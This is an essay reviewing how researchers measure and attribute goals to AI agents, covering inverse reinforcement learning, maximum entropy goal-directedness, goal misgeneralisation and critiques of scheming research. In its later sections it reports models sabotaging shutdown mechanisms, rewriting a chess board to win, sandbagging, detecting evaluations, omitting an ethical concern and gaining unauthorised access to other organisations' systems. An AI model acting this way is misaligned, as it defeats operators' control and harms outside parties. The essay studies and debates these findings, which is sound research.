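Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They accept that attributing goals helps people predict complex agents. But several attributions can each predict well in their own context, so a measure can show only how well some formal model fits the system.

Rajcic and Søgaard first raise the problem of granularity. Besides asking whether the mouse wants this cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger, we can ask whether it would chase a replacement piece or cheese it could not eat until later, and whether cream cheese or legal ownership of the cheese would satisfy it. More generally, if propositions p₁ to pₙ describe one goal, adding a proposition pₙ₊₁ describes a narrower one. Whenever the mouse achieves the narrower goal, it also achieves the wider one, so we cannot tell from its successes alone which it was pursuing.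 Experimenters can answer many of these questions by offering the mouse alternatives, but there are always more descriptions to distinguish. Rajcic and Søgaard think that goals precise enough to leave no further distinctions would be impractical outside toy examples.

Looking inside the mouse brings other problems. Different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, which is called multiple realisation. Even a single system may have several algorithms for finding cheese, so a detector that looks for one internal signature could miss the others. The mouse may also have no internal representation of the goal. In experiments by El-Gaby and colleagues (2024), mice learned the general structure of a task and their brains tracked progress through it. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as evidence that an animal can reach a goal without representing it explicitly.

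Goals may also depend partly on the environment. A mouse might be seeking cheese even if it is only aware of seeking something yellow. An astronaut traveling to the Evening Star is traveling to Venus, whether or not she knows they are the same. In cases like these, a complete description of the agent's internals would not reveal its goal.

Other agents add a further difficulty. If a mouse sees another mouse walk away from the smell of cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse may be reasoning about it in the same way. The models behind measures such as maximum entropy goal-directedness treat an agent as acting alone. Models that include this mutual guessing quickly require too much computation to use.

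### How far their experiment reaches

Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether a system's goals can be read from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained up to 1,000 linear neural networks, each on one of two artificial tasks. Both tasks involved separating points drawn from two bell-shaped distributions, but the distributions differed between tasks. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither kind did better than chance once there were enough networks for a fair test. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

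This conclusion is stronger than the result supports. A network's weights determine how it will sort any point. If the two tasks require different dividing lines, anyone can tell the networks apart by testing each on points from both tasks and seeing which it sorts correctly. In that case the weights contain the answer, in a form that the second classifier failed to learn. If one dividing line works for both tasks, the networks may all be doing the same thing, and chance is the best score anyone should expect.

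A classifier could fail on weights that contain the answer because the same network can be written as many different lists of weights. If a network has a middle layer of ten units, those units can be put in 3,628,800 different orders without changing what the network computes, and almost every order gives a different list. Two networks that have learned the same task may therefore look quite different to a classifier that reads the weights in order. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the classifier's own biases might explain the result, but they doubt it because both kinds of classifier failed.

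Researchers who study a large agent usually compare the activations of one network as it processes different inputs, so they do not need a code that a thousand separately trained networks share. Sorting points is also a very simple goal, since a network that does it never chooses between means or tries again after failing. The experiment is evidence against a universal detector that could read goals from the raw weights of an unfamiliar network, but it gives little reason to doubt that researchers could find a goal in the activations of an agent they know well.

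### What the observer does and does not choose

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a measure of goal-directedness relates a model to a system, but this does not put the result under the observer's control. A car's speed also depends on what one measures it against, such as the road or another car. Once someone has chosen, there is a correct answer. Similarly, once an auditor has said what she means by "seeks the coin" and which situations she has in mind, it is a matter of fact how well that description predicts the agent. Some descriptions will do better than others over the same situations. (The comparison is not perfect, because physicists have formulas for converting one measure of speed into another, and nobody has such formulas for goal vocabularies.)

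The granularity problem also looks less serious if several descriptions can be correct at once. "Seeks cheese" may predict which way the mouse will turn, while "seeks relief from hunger" predicts that it will stop once it has eaten enough. The two descriptions conflict only when they predict different things about the same situation, and an experimenter can create such a situation, for example by building a maze with bread at one end and cheese-scented wax at the other.

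Rajcic and Søgaard might accept much of this. They do not object to using the existing measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. They would prefer to place agents in realistic simulations and observe features such as persistence, without trying to define or detect goals. But someone still has to decide what counts as persistence. It could mean sending the same failed request for a file 50 times, or finding another way to get the file.

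### A log of beliefs and goals

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes interpreting AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is raining or wanting the rain to stop. He argues that knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition is not enough either, because a system that represents a war might be predicting it or trying to start it.

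Chalmers's central challenge is to build a thought logger, which would keep a running list of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, it might record that the program's goal is to win, that it assigns an 80% chance to winning if it makes a certain queen move, and that it now has the goal of making that move. Chalmers wants to avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, so he allows "generalised" attitudes that do not require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat can have the goal that the room be at 70 degrees. He expects researchers to refine crude categories like "desire" as they go. He also thinks a system's behaviour can have several good explanations. A description of its algorithm may predict its actions better than a description of its goals, but the goals can make clear why it acted.

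Current methods identify beliefs more easily than goals. To train a probe to detect whether a network represents a black piece on a certain square, researchers need examples in which they already know whether the square holds a black piece. Chalmers points out that they have no such independent information about goals. A researcher who labels her examples "seeks the coin" is assuming the description she hoped to check.

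*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, applies an older objection from Quine and Donald Davidson. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit an agent equally well, in which case a thought log would partly reflect the choices of whoever built the logger. In the corridor, for example, an agent that walks away from a coin on the left may want to go right, or it may want the coin and believe that coins are always on the right. Davidson's interpreters could use only behaviour, but Chalmers would also use facts about a system's internal workings, which might show whether the agent had registered where the coin was. That would rule out some interpretations, but more than one might remain.

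Friedman and Duede object that probes are too blunt for some important distinctions. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Acceptance and belief can both guide what she says in court, and the difference appears when the context or the stakes change. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start from behaviour in many settings and combine it with evidence from inside the model. Goals should be studied in the same way. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) is more hopeful about internal methods, and suggests looking for close functional analogues of beliefs and intentions while the dispute about real ones continues.

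### Interpretation without human-centred assumptions

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) think researchers pay too much attention to what goes on inside AI systems. They imagine a neural network called SmartCredit, which gives a mortgage applicant named Lucie a score of 550. Tracing the calculations does not explain why that number is about her creditworthiness, just as studying the molecules in a banknote does not explain why it is valuable. In both cases the explanation has to include history and social practice. On this view, there is nothing strange about the mouse that seeks cheese by looking for something yellow, because its environment helps determine what it is after. An observer therefore has to study the environment too, but this does not show that there is no fact about the mouse's goal.

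Philosophers have theories of how surroundings determine what thoughts and words are about, but Cappelen and Dever think these theories rely too heavily on human beings. One such theory might hold that a man's visual experience represents a snake because recognising snakes helped his ancestors to survive. AI systems have no ancestors of that sort. Cappelen and Dever propose "anthropocentric abstraction", which means keeping the general form of a theory and removing what is specific to humans. For example, training might take the place of evolution. It is hard to know how much to remove, because a theory with too much removed would imply only that meaning has some connection with the outside world.

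This advice is hard to follow. Friedman and Duede report that Cappelen and Dever have since used Schroeder's list of eight features to argue that language models have desires. The list includes pleasure, pain and reproduction. A system doesn't need all eight, but somebody has to decide how many are enough. A list based on animals may also leave out whatever makes a language model's behaviour coherent.

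When several theories are available, Cappelen and Dever recommend the one that would give interpreters the most knowledge. Their examples are simple outputs such as "high risk", so applying this recommendation to an agent's goals goes beyond what they worked out. Doing so would make the choice of vocabulary depend partly on what auditors need to know. A developer worried about sabotage may need different words from one worried about wasted computing time. Both would still need words that lead to true predictions, so "seeks the coin" would help neither with an agent that goes right wherever the coin is.

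## How do measures of goal-directedness depend on the chosen variables?

Several research groups have written formulas that score how well a goal explains an agent's behaviour. Two auditors who give such a formula the same goal and the same record will get the same score. But someone must first choose the variables, which are the features of the situation and its outcome that the formula uses. In the corridor these might be the coin's position, the direction the agent walks and the end it reaches. If nobody includes the coin's position, the auditors can't use the formula to measure how the agent responds to it.

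### Inferring a utility function from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each step an agent takes, and an algorithm searches for a policy that earns a high total. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer starts with an agent's policy, or a record of its actions, and searches for a reward function that would make that policy the best one available. The total reward over a run then serves as the agent's utility function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described three algorithms for this task, which they hoped would help machines learn skills from experts and help scientists work out what a natural system is optimising.

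Ng and Russell's main difficulty was that a single policy can be optimal for many reward functions. A reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out. For agents that choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that the logarithm of the agent's policy is itself a reward function that reproduces the policy. If an agent goes right 90% of the time and left 10% of the time, a reward of log 0.9 for going right and log 0.1 for going left reproduces its behaviour exactly, but only by restating that behaviour as a preference.

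Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function that best separates the observed policy from its alternatives. This gives a single answer, but the researchers supply the rule for choosing it, and the agent's behaviour does not support that rule over another.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity about the reward would remain even with unlimited data. Some of it comes from potential shaping, which assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The discount rate γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole run the additions cancel, except for the number attached to the starting state, which the agent cannot change, so the best policy stays the same. In the corridor,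 a shaped reward might be positive for every step towards the coin and negative for every step away, so that the agent seems to value the walk as well as reaching the coin.

For slightly erratic agents, if the observer knows the discount rate, how the environment works and what the agent would do in every state, this is the only ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits that theorem to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for economists' models of choice. An auditor rarely knows all three. She sees the agent act only in the states that come up, and the corridor problem arises from the other states.

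Skalse and colleagues note that ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer to the question being asked. Potential shaping, for example, is harmless to someone who only wants to copy the agent's behaviour. They also note that a reward function can take any value on steps that the environment makes impossible. In the training corridor, no step can end at a coin on the left or at a right-hand end without a coin. "Seeks the coin" and "goes right" differ only on steps like these, which become possible once the coin moves.

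### Goals built from a list of features

Real environments have too many states for an observer to assign each one its own reward. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by assuming that an expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

The researcher supplies the features f₁ to fₙ, and the algorithm searches for weights and for an artificial agent that collects, on average, as much of each feature as the expert does. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that matching these amounts is enough to imitate the expert but does not determine the weights.

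The algorithm can only return a goal that is a weighted combination of the listed features. Suppose the coin is now at a random end of the corridor, the agent still always goes right, and "reached the coin" is the only listed feature. The agent reaches the coin in half of the episodes, as would an agent that chose its direction at random. A weight of zero therefore matches the data, and the algorithm can report that the agent has no goal, even though the agent goes right every time. Because the two agents' feature totals are the same, the auditor would discover that something was missing only if she compared their individual choices.

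### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer which goal an agent has, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how strongly an agent's behaviour suggests that it is pursuing a given goal. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), builds on Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. MEG quantifies how much it helps.

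In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a short track, and cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end. The first step is to write down the variables and how they affect one another. The cheese's position S influences the mouse's move D, and S and D together determine T, whether the mouse gets the cheese. The second step is to propose that D is a decision and T its target, and to give T a utility function U, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

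The third step is to work out what a mouse with this goal would do. A clumsy mouse may want cheese as much as a skilful one, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success the mouse could achieve. For each level they take the policy with the highest entropy, which is the most random policy that succeeds that often. This avoids assumptions that the goal does not require. If the mouse makes only one decision, then under each of these policies it goes towards the cheese with some fixed probability, wherever the cheese is.

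Last, they find which of these policies best predicts the mouse's actual moves, and compare its predictions with guesses made at random:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

Here π is the agent's actual policy, and π′ ranges over the maximum entropy policies for U. Pa_D is the set of variables that directly influence the decision D, such as the position of the cheese, and |D| is the number of options. E_π is the average over the situations and actions that occur when the agent follows π, and the logarithms are natural. The sum covers every decision in a run, so longer tasks can produce higher scores.

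Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The policy that predicts it best also heads for the cheese 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's moves is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½ = −0.69. The MEG score is the difference, 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19. For one choice between two options, the score ranges from 0 for a mouse that moves at random to 0.69 for one that always heads for the cheese.

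The MEG score does not change if someone doubles all the utilities or adds a constant to them. In a simpler method that feeds the utility function straight into a standard model of choice, doubling the utilities would improve predictive accuracy from −0.13 to −0.018 for the mouse that always gets the cheese, though nothing about the mouse has changed. MEG is also zero for any outcome that the agent cannot influence. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version of the measure that would give this mouse a negative score.

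An observer who doesn't know the utility function can specify only the target variables and take the highest score that any utility function of them achieves. For the cheese, there are essentially three functions to try: the mouse prefers getting it, prefers missing it, or doesn't care. The observer doesn't have to guess the exact goal, but she still has to guess which variables it concerns.

### The corridor in numbers

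Suppose the agent starts in the middle of the corridor, can see the coin, and chooses once between left and right. It always goes right. The table gives its MEG score for three possible targets.

| Proposed target | Coin always on the right (training) | Coin at a random end (afterwards) |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | 0.69 | 0 |
| The right-hand end | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| The coin in training, the right-hand end afterwards | 0.69 | 0.69 |

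In training, a perfect coin-seeker and an agent whose goal was to be on the right would both go right every time, so both models give probability 1 to everything the agent does. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so each scores 0 + 0.69.

When the coin moves, a model of an agent that goes to the coin with probability p assigns the agent's actual choice probability p if the coin is on the right and 1 − p if it is on the left. The average log probability is ½ log p + ½ log(1 − p). This is highest when p is ½, where it equals −0.69, so the coin's score as a goal is exactly 0. A model of an agent that wants to be on the right still predicts every move.

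The score for the coin depends on how often the coin moves. If the auditor puts the coin on the left in only 10% of episodes, the best model goes to the coin 90% of the time and the coin scores 0.37. That is almost twice what the cheese scored for a mouse that really was heading for it most of the time. An auditor who reported only the average could make a failed hypothesis look plausible, even though the episodes with the coin on the left refuted it.

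The third target is grue-like, and the measure allows it because targets can include things the agent doesn't control, such as the date or an instruction. It scores as well as the right-hand end in both columns. The formula doesn't penalise it for changing halfway through, just as Bayes' rule didn't penalise "all emeralds are grue". The auditor can still dismiss it using facts from outside the measure. If the agent's network has not changed since training and the agent cannot detect whether training is over, it cannot switch goals at that point. If the agent can detect this, she would have to take the third target seriously.

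### What happened in CoinRun

The experiment by Langosco and colleagues came before MEG and was much larger than the corridor. They trained their CoinRun agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which also ended the episode. Obstacles and enemies varied a great deal between levels, which is why the agent could play well on levels it had never seen. But the coin was always in the same place, so the agent did not need to learn what the reward was for.

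Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but appears to use them for a different goal. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies, gets stuck or acts without any apparent purpose. When they put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became far more likely to go for it in the test. (The figures for the corridor are tidier than reality. CoinRun agents get a misplaced coin slightly more often than they would if they ignored it completely, so "the coin" might score a little above zero there.)

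Having a coin in view also made no discernible difference to the critic's values when Langosco and colleagues compared them across 950 images from different stages of the levels.

In another of their games, the agent used keys to open chests and received a reward only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

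They also tested a formal method for distinguishing the two kinds of failure, using artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. They calculated how probable each path would be if it came from an agent pursuing some goal on a list, or from a "device", a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. For paths that wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point, the probability was 0.07. The method recognised misdirected agents because its list of goals contained every accessible square, including the one they were heading for. If the list had contained only the goal's current position, the same paths would have fitted the agent explanation badly.

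Two candidate goals can also be too few to describe an agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. The agent could also pick up shields, which destroyed any monster that hit it. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around, so shields were valuable. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, though it did not ignore apples altogether. Its behaviour fell between wanting shields only when they were useful and always preferring them to apples, so an auditor who allowed only those two descriptions would have misreported it.

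Shah and colleagues found the same kind of failure in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They prompted it with ten worked examples that each requested the values of two unknowns from a user and then evaluated an expression such as "x + y − 3". When they gave it an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, the model output a question about the value of 6. The examples were equally consistent with a task of evaluating the expression and a task of asking a question first and then evaluating it.

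### Actions, omissions and narrower goals

MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. In the extreme case, where the variables are the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, provided the set of utility functions is rich enough. An agent that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly predictable if we suppose that it wants to do exactly that. They therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would tell us little. They avoid the problem by choosing targets that exclude the agent's actions.

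The corridor comes close to this extreme. The agent makes one choice and then arrives, so "reaches the right-hand end" means almost the same as "walks right". The robot with one-way wheels and the robot with a route planner would therefore both score 0.69. The score is more informative when the agent has to take different actions on different occasions to reach the end.

Conversely, an agent's score will be misleadingly low if it pursues something that nobody thought to measure, or if the chosen variable is too coarse. Suppose an agent walks towards every gold coin and away from every silver one, and sees each kind equally often. It scores 0 if the target variable records only whether it got a coin, but 0.69 if the variable records which kind. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend reading MEG as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides. A low score does not establish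 that an agent has no goal. On this reading, Rajcic and Søgaard are partly right about the observer's role.

The best-scoring goal may also differ from the one that produced the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without falling off a cliff that runs along the top row. Wind blows it one square further up than intended 30% of the time. It receives +10 on a goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. They made the task easier in stages by extending the goal one to four squares along the top row and down the far side. For each version they calculated an optimal policy and scored it against the true reward. They also used a small neural network to search for the highest-scoring utility function over positions.

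| Length of goal region | Score for the true reward | Average score for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

In the larger regions, the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted this better than the true reward did, because many other policies would also have done well on the true reward. So the measure gave a higher score to a narrower goal than the one the researchers had optimised the policy for. This result is correct for predicting behaviour in this grid, but it could mislead someone who wanted to know what would happen if the nearest squares became unreachable. An agent that planned afresh for the true reward would then go to the other goal squares, while one that valued only the nearest squares would have no reason to.

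In the first row, the true reward scored 37.8, but the best function the search found averaged only 34.3. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that such a search guarantees only a lower bound, so a low result may mean that the search missed a better goal.

The scores also depend on the kind of mistakes built into the model. When an agent moved at random one time in ten and otherwise acted optimally, its score for the true reward was only 2.4, while the best function found scored 26.1. A likely reason is that MEG's models assign lower probability to mistakes that lose more reward. An agent that slips as often beside a cliff as anywhere else can therefore appear indifferent to falling.

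According to a theorem in the same work, if an agent's decisions can affect a target only through some intermediate variable, the agent's score for that variable is at least as high as its score for the target. So if an agent can affect a chest only by using a key, it will score at least as high for the key as for the chest, even if it fetches the key only to open the chest. This helps detect long-term goals early, since an agent that is trying to influence next week must also try to influence tomorrow. But it also makes ends harder to separate from means. Langosco and colleagues could not have learned from a high score for keys whether their agent valued keys for their own sake. They found out by making keys plentiful.

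### Predicting an agent in new conditions

MEG describes behaviour in the conditions where someone measured it. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so spend their time in different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring agents under deliberate changes to the environment might separate true goals from those that merely happened to fit. (How an auditor should choose such changes is a question of method that comes later.)

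*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows exactly how much an observer who knows an agent's goal can infer from its past behaviour about its behaviour in new conditions. The result applies to agents that act as if guided by a world model, a set of beliefs about what causes what. It assumes that the agent chooses whatever it expects to serve its utility best, that the observer can see the utility of each outcome, and that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where the observer watches it. The paper calls this last assumption grounding.

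One example is an AI system that chooses between treatments A and B. In the data, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level, and for them B always works and A works half the time. Doctors then consider using the system for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at that level. Two world models fit the data equally well. The first implies that B would work for 80% of these patients and A for 20%, so a system with that model would prescribe B. The second implies that B would work for 40% and A for 80%, so a system with that model would prescribe A. Nobody can tell from the data which model the system has.

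The observer cannot rule out that the system would choose A, because the response at that blood pressure is known for only 40% of patients. In that group, the patients B helps outnumber those A helps by 20% of the whole population. The other 60% have never been observed at that blood pressure, and in the worst case for B, A would help all of them and B none. B's overall lead could therefore be as low as 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. If 80% of patients naturally had that blood pressure and responded to treatment in the same way, B's lead among them would be 0.4 of the whole population, and the remaining patients could reduce that lead by at most 0.2. The observer could then be sure that the system would not choose A.

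Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their formula identifies when an observer can rule out at least one action, provided she knows exactly which variables someone will fix and at what values. Data from several environments narrow the possibilities further. But if she knows only that something about a variable will change, past behaviour rules out no actions. Even in familiar conditions, no amount of behaviour can reveal certain beliefs, such as whether an agent thinks a decision would have served a person equally well had they belonged to a different group.

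These results assume that the observer has identified the agent's utility correctly, and the auditors in the corridor have not. Bellot and colleagues consider what happens if the medical system has learned its own notion of health instead of the measured one. Without assuming how the two are related, the observer can predict nothing about new conditions. If she can assume that patients who are healthy on the official measure are also healthy by the system's notion at least 90% of the time, she can still predict something. The lowest possible lead for B falls from −0.4 to −0.64, where −1 would mean she knew nothing.

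That assumption is hard to check from good behaviour alone. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that a system with the wrong objective may still be helpful and compliant because this serves its objective for now. Its notion of success would then match the official one throughout testing, and an observer might overestimate how closely the two are related.

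### Goals and ability

An agent that fails to get the coin may not want it, or may be unable to reach it. Most measures of goal-directedness, including MEG, do not separate these possibilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

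goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allowed, even if it did the task badly. Suppose two-block towers built at random average 15 cm in height, a model's towers average 16.5 cm, and the model could average 17 cm if it made full use of its measuring skills. Its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

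Everitt and colleagues estimated a model's full ability by splitting each task into parts and testing the parts separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measuring tool made random errors. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts in which a builder made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

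They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and remarked that it should probably take several measurements, but continued without taking more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use of their abilities. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but no better than the others when it also had to plan the arrangement, so its goal-directedness score on that task was lower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

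These models are now old, but the comparison is still useful because an auditor who recorded only tower height could have mistaken a lack of effort for a lack of skill. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which is some reason to think the score reflects a lasting trait. But all the main tasks involved stacking blocks, so it is uncertain how far the trait extends.

The method's scores can depend on how someone chooses to divide a task into parts. Everitt and colleagues accept that a model with a full score on one division might fall short on another. The method also assumes that models try hard on the small parts. A model that made little effort there too would seem less able than it is and get too high a score. Finally, the method measures only effort towards the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly,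 which conflicts with measuring a block many times. Such a model would get a low score for building towers, and an auditor who had not listed brevity among the possible goals could conclude that it was hardly pursuing a goal.

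## Where have researchers' labels shaped what they found?

Researchers who look for dangerous goals in language models often call what they are looking for "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI (2025) argue that research on scheming risks repeating the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. They object that much of the evidence would look the same if the models' behavior had a more ordinary explanation. They do not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely.

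### What Terrace counted

Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised the chimpanzee Washoe like a child and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Admirers thought she had invented a compound, but she may have signed "water" and then "bird" because she could see both. Researchers at the time tended to record the most impressive signs and had no estimate of how often such combinations would occur by chance.

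Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, began with the same hopes and imagined taking his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, to the African jungle as an interpreter. He documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers and counted the signs. After many hours of video, he found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim to make the sign that suited the occasion. One famous 16-sign "sentence" of Nim's used only five different signs and amounted to asking for an orange over and over. Terrace asked whether the apes had simply learned that a flurry of signs for food or tickles made the treat come sooner. Funders withdrew from the field after he published.

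A note that lists only the signs the chimpanzee Nim made is consistent with both "produced a sentence" and "signed until the orange came." Terrace could distinguish between them because he also looked at the order of the signs and at the trainers' behavior, which the notes left out.

### Hacking, wavering and knowing

Summerfield and colleagues find similar problems in several studies of language models. In one, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, had reasoning models play chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. Some models tried to win by tampering with the board or disabling their opponent. Summerfield and colleagues accept this finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games, compared with 8% for DeepSeek R1. But the study also counted unexpected moves as "hacks", because an agent might make one intentionally to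 confuse the engine. Poor players make unexpected moves too, so a model could be counted as cheating because it was bad at chess. The narrower label "tried to rewrite the board" does not have this problem.

Other studies frame an ordinary conflict between instructions as a menacing story. Researchers might tell a model both to answer as many questions as possible and to shut itself down. If the model sometimes keeps answering, they report that it tries to avoid shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues compare this with a model that is instructed to recommend one dessert but has information that another is better. Nobody would conclude that this model threatens humanity if it sometimes recommended one dessert and sometimes the other.

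Running the dessert version would be informative whatever the result. If models wavered over desserts as often as over shutdown, and the same wording changes stopped the wavering in both cases, "resists shutdown" would be too specific a label, and "wavers between conflicting instructions" would fit better. If they wavered much more over shutdown, the more menacing label would mark a real difference in the model's behavior. Under either result, the shutdown failure would be more serious, because a wrong dessert can be replaced, while an operator who cannot turn off an agent may have no second chance.

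The word "knows" causes a different problem. In a study called "Language models often know when they are being evaluated", researchers showed models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models did better than chance. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a network trained to sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes does not know whether its own computer is indoors. Sorting other people's transcripts is some evidence of an ability that a model could use on its own situation, but it does not show that the model does so. A later AISI evaluation shows how much the definition matters. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its own reasoning in 2% of runs. When they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified such a test. Either figure could appear in a report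 as the model's "evaluation awareness". (Other researchers try to read this awareness from activations.)

Omissions are also easy to mislabel. In one study, a model followed an instruction to write positive comments about an electric-car company's research. When later asked to report any unethical requests, it did not mention that one. The study called this spontaneous deception, but the model may not have classified the request as unethical.

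### Why researchers keep the goal words

Not all research on scheming has these faults. Summerfield and colleagues note that more studies now use control conditions and that some researchers preregister parts of their analysis. People who run the experiments often worry about overinterpretation too. Palisade Research wrote in December 2025 that current behavioural research mostly produces existence proofs, which show that a model can do something under certain conditions but give little evidence of when or why it will. An existence proof can still be enough to act on, because a developer who learns that a model rewrites the board to win at chess has a problem to fix, whether or not "scheming" is the right word for it.

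Less dramatic explanations of a model's behavior are also hypotheses about its goals. In one study of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. Summerfield and colleagues rightly say that we should expect this from a model that follows instructions. But describing the model as one that "follows instructions" is also a choice about which situations to group together, and that description can fail to predict behavior in new conditions, just as "seeks the coin" can.

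Summerfield and colleagues also compare a language model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster reveals little about what he wants or how he behaves offstage. The comparison works less well for models with tools, which can affect real systems even if they are only playing a part. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to it.

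Refusing to use goal words would therefore make it harder to predict what an agent will do next. A security team that knows only which commands an agent ran can block those commands, but a team with good evidence that the agent is trying to get into a particular system can also expect it to try another route. Wrongly believing that apes could talk, or that they could not, did little damage outside the field. Missing a real goal in an AI agent could do much more, which is a reason to investigate weak evidence promptly while still describing it as weak.

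### Self-preservation or unclear instructions?

In May 2025, Palisade gave models from four companies a series of easy maths problems. After the third problem, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next one. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction about shutdown. Palisade then added an instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down". Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reports that every Claude, Gemini and Grok model then complied, while OpenAI's Codex-mini failed to comply in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1.

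Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, doubted that this was self-preservation, because it was unclear from the instructions whether allowing shutdown or finishing the maths took priority. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next step was to request the problem that would trigger the shutdown.

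| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
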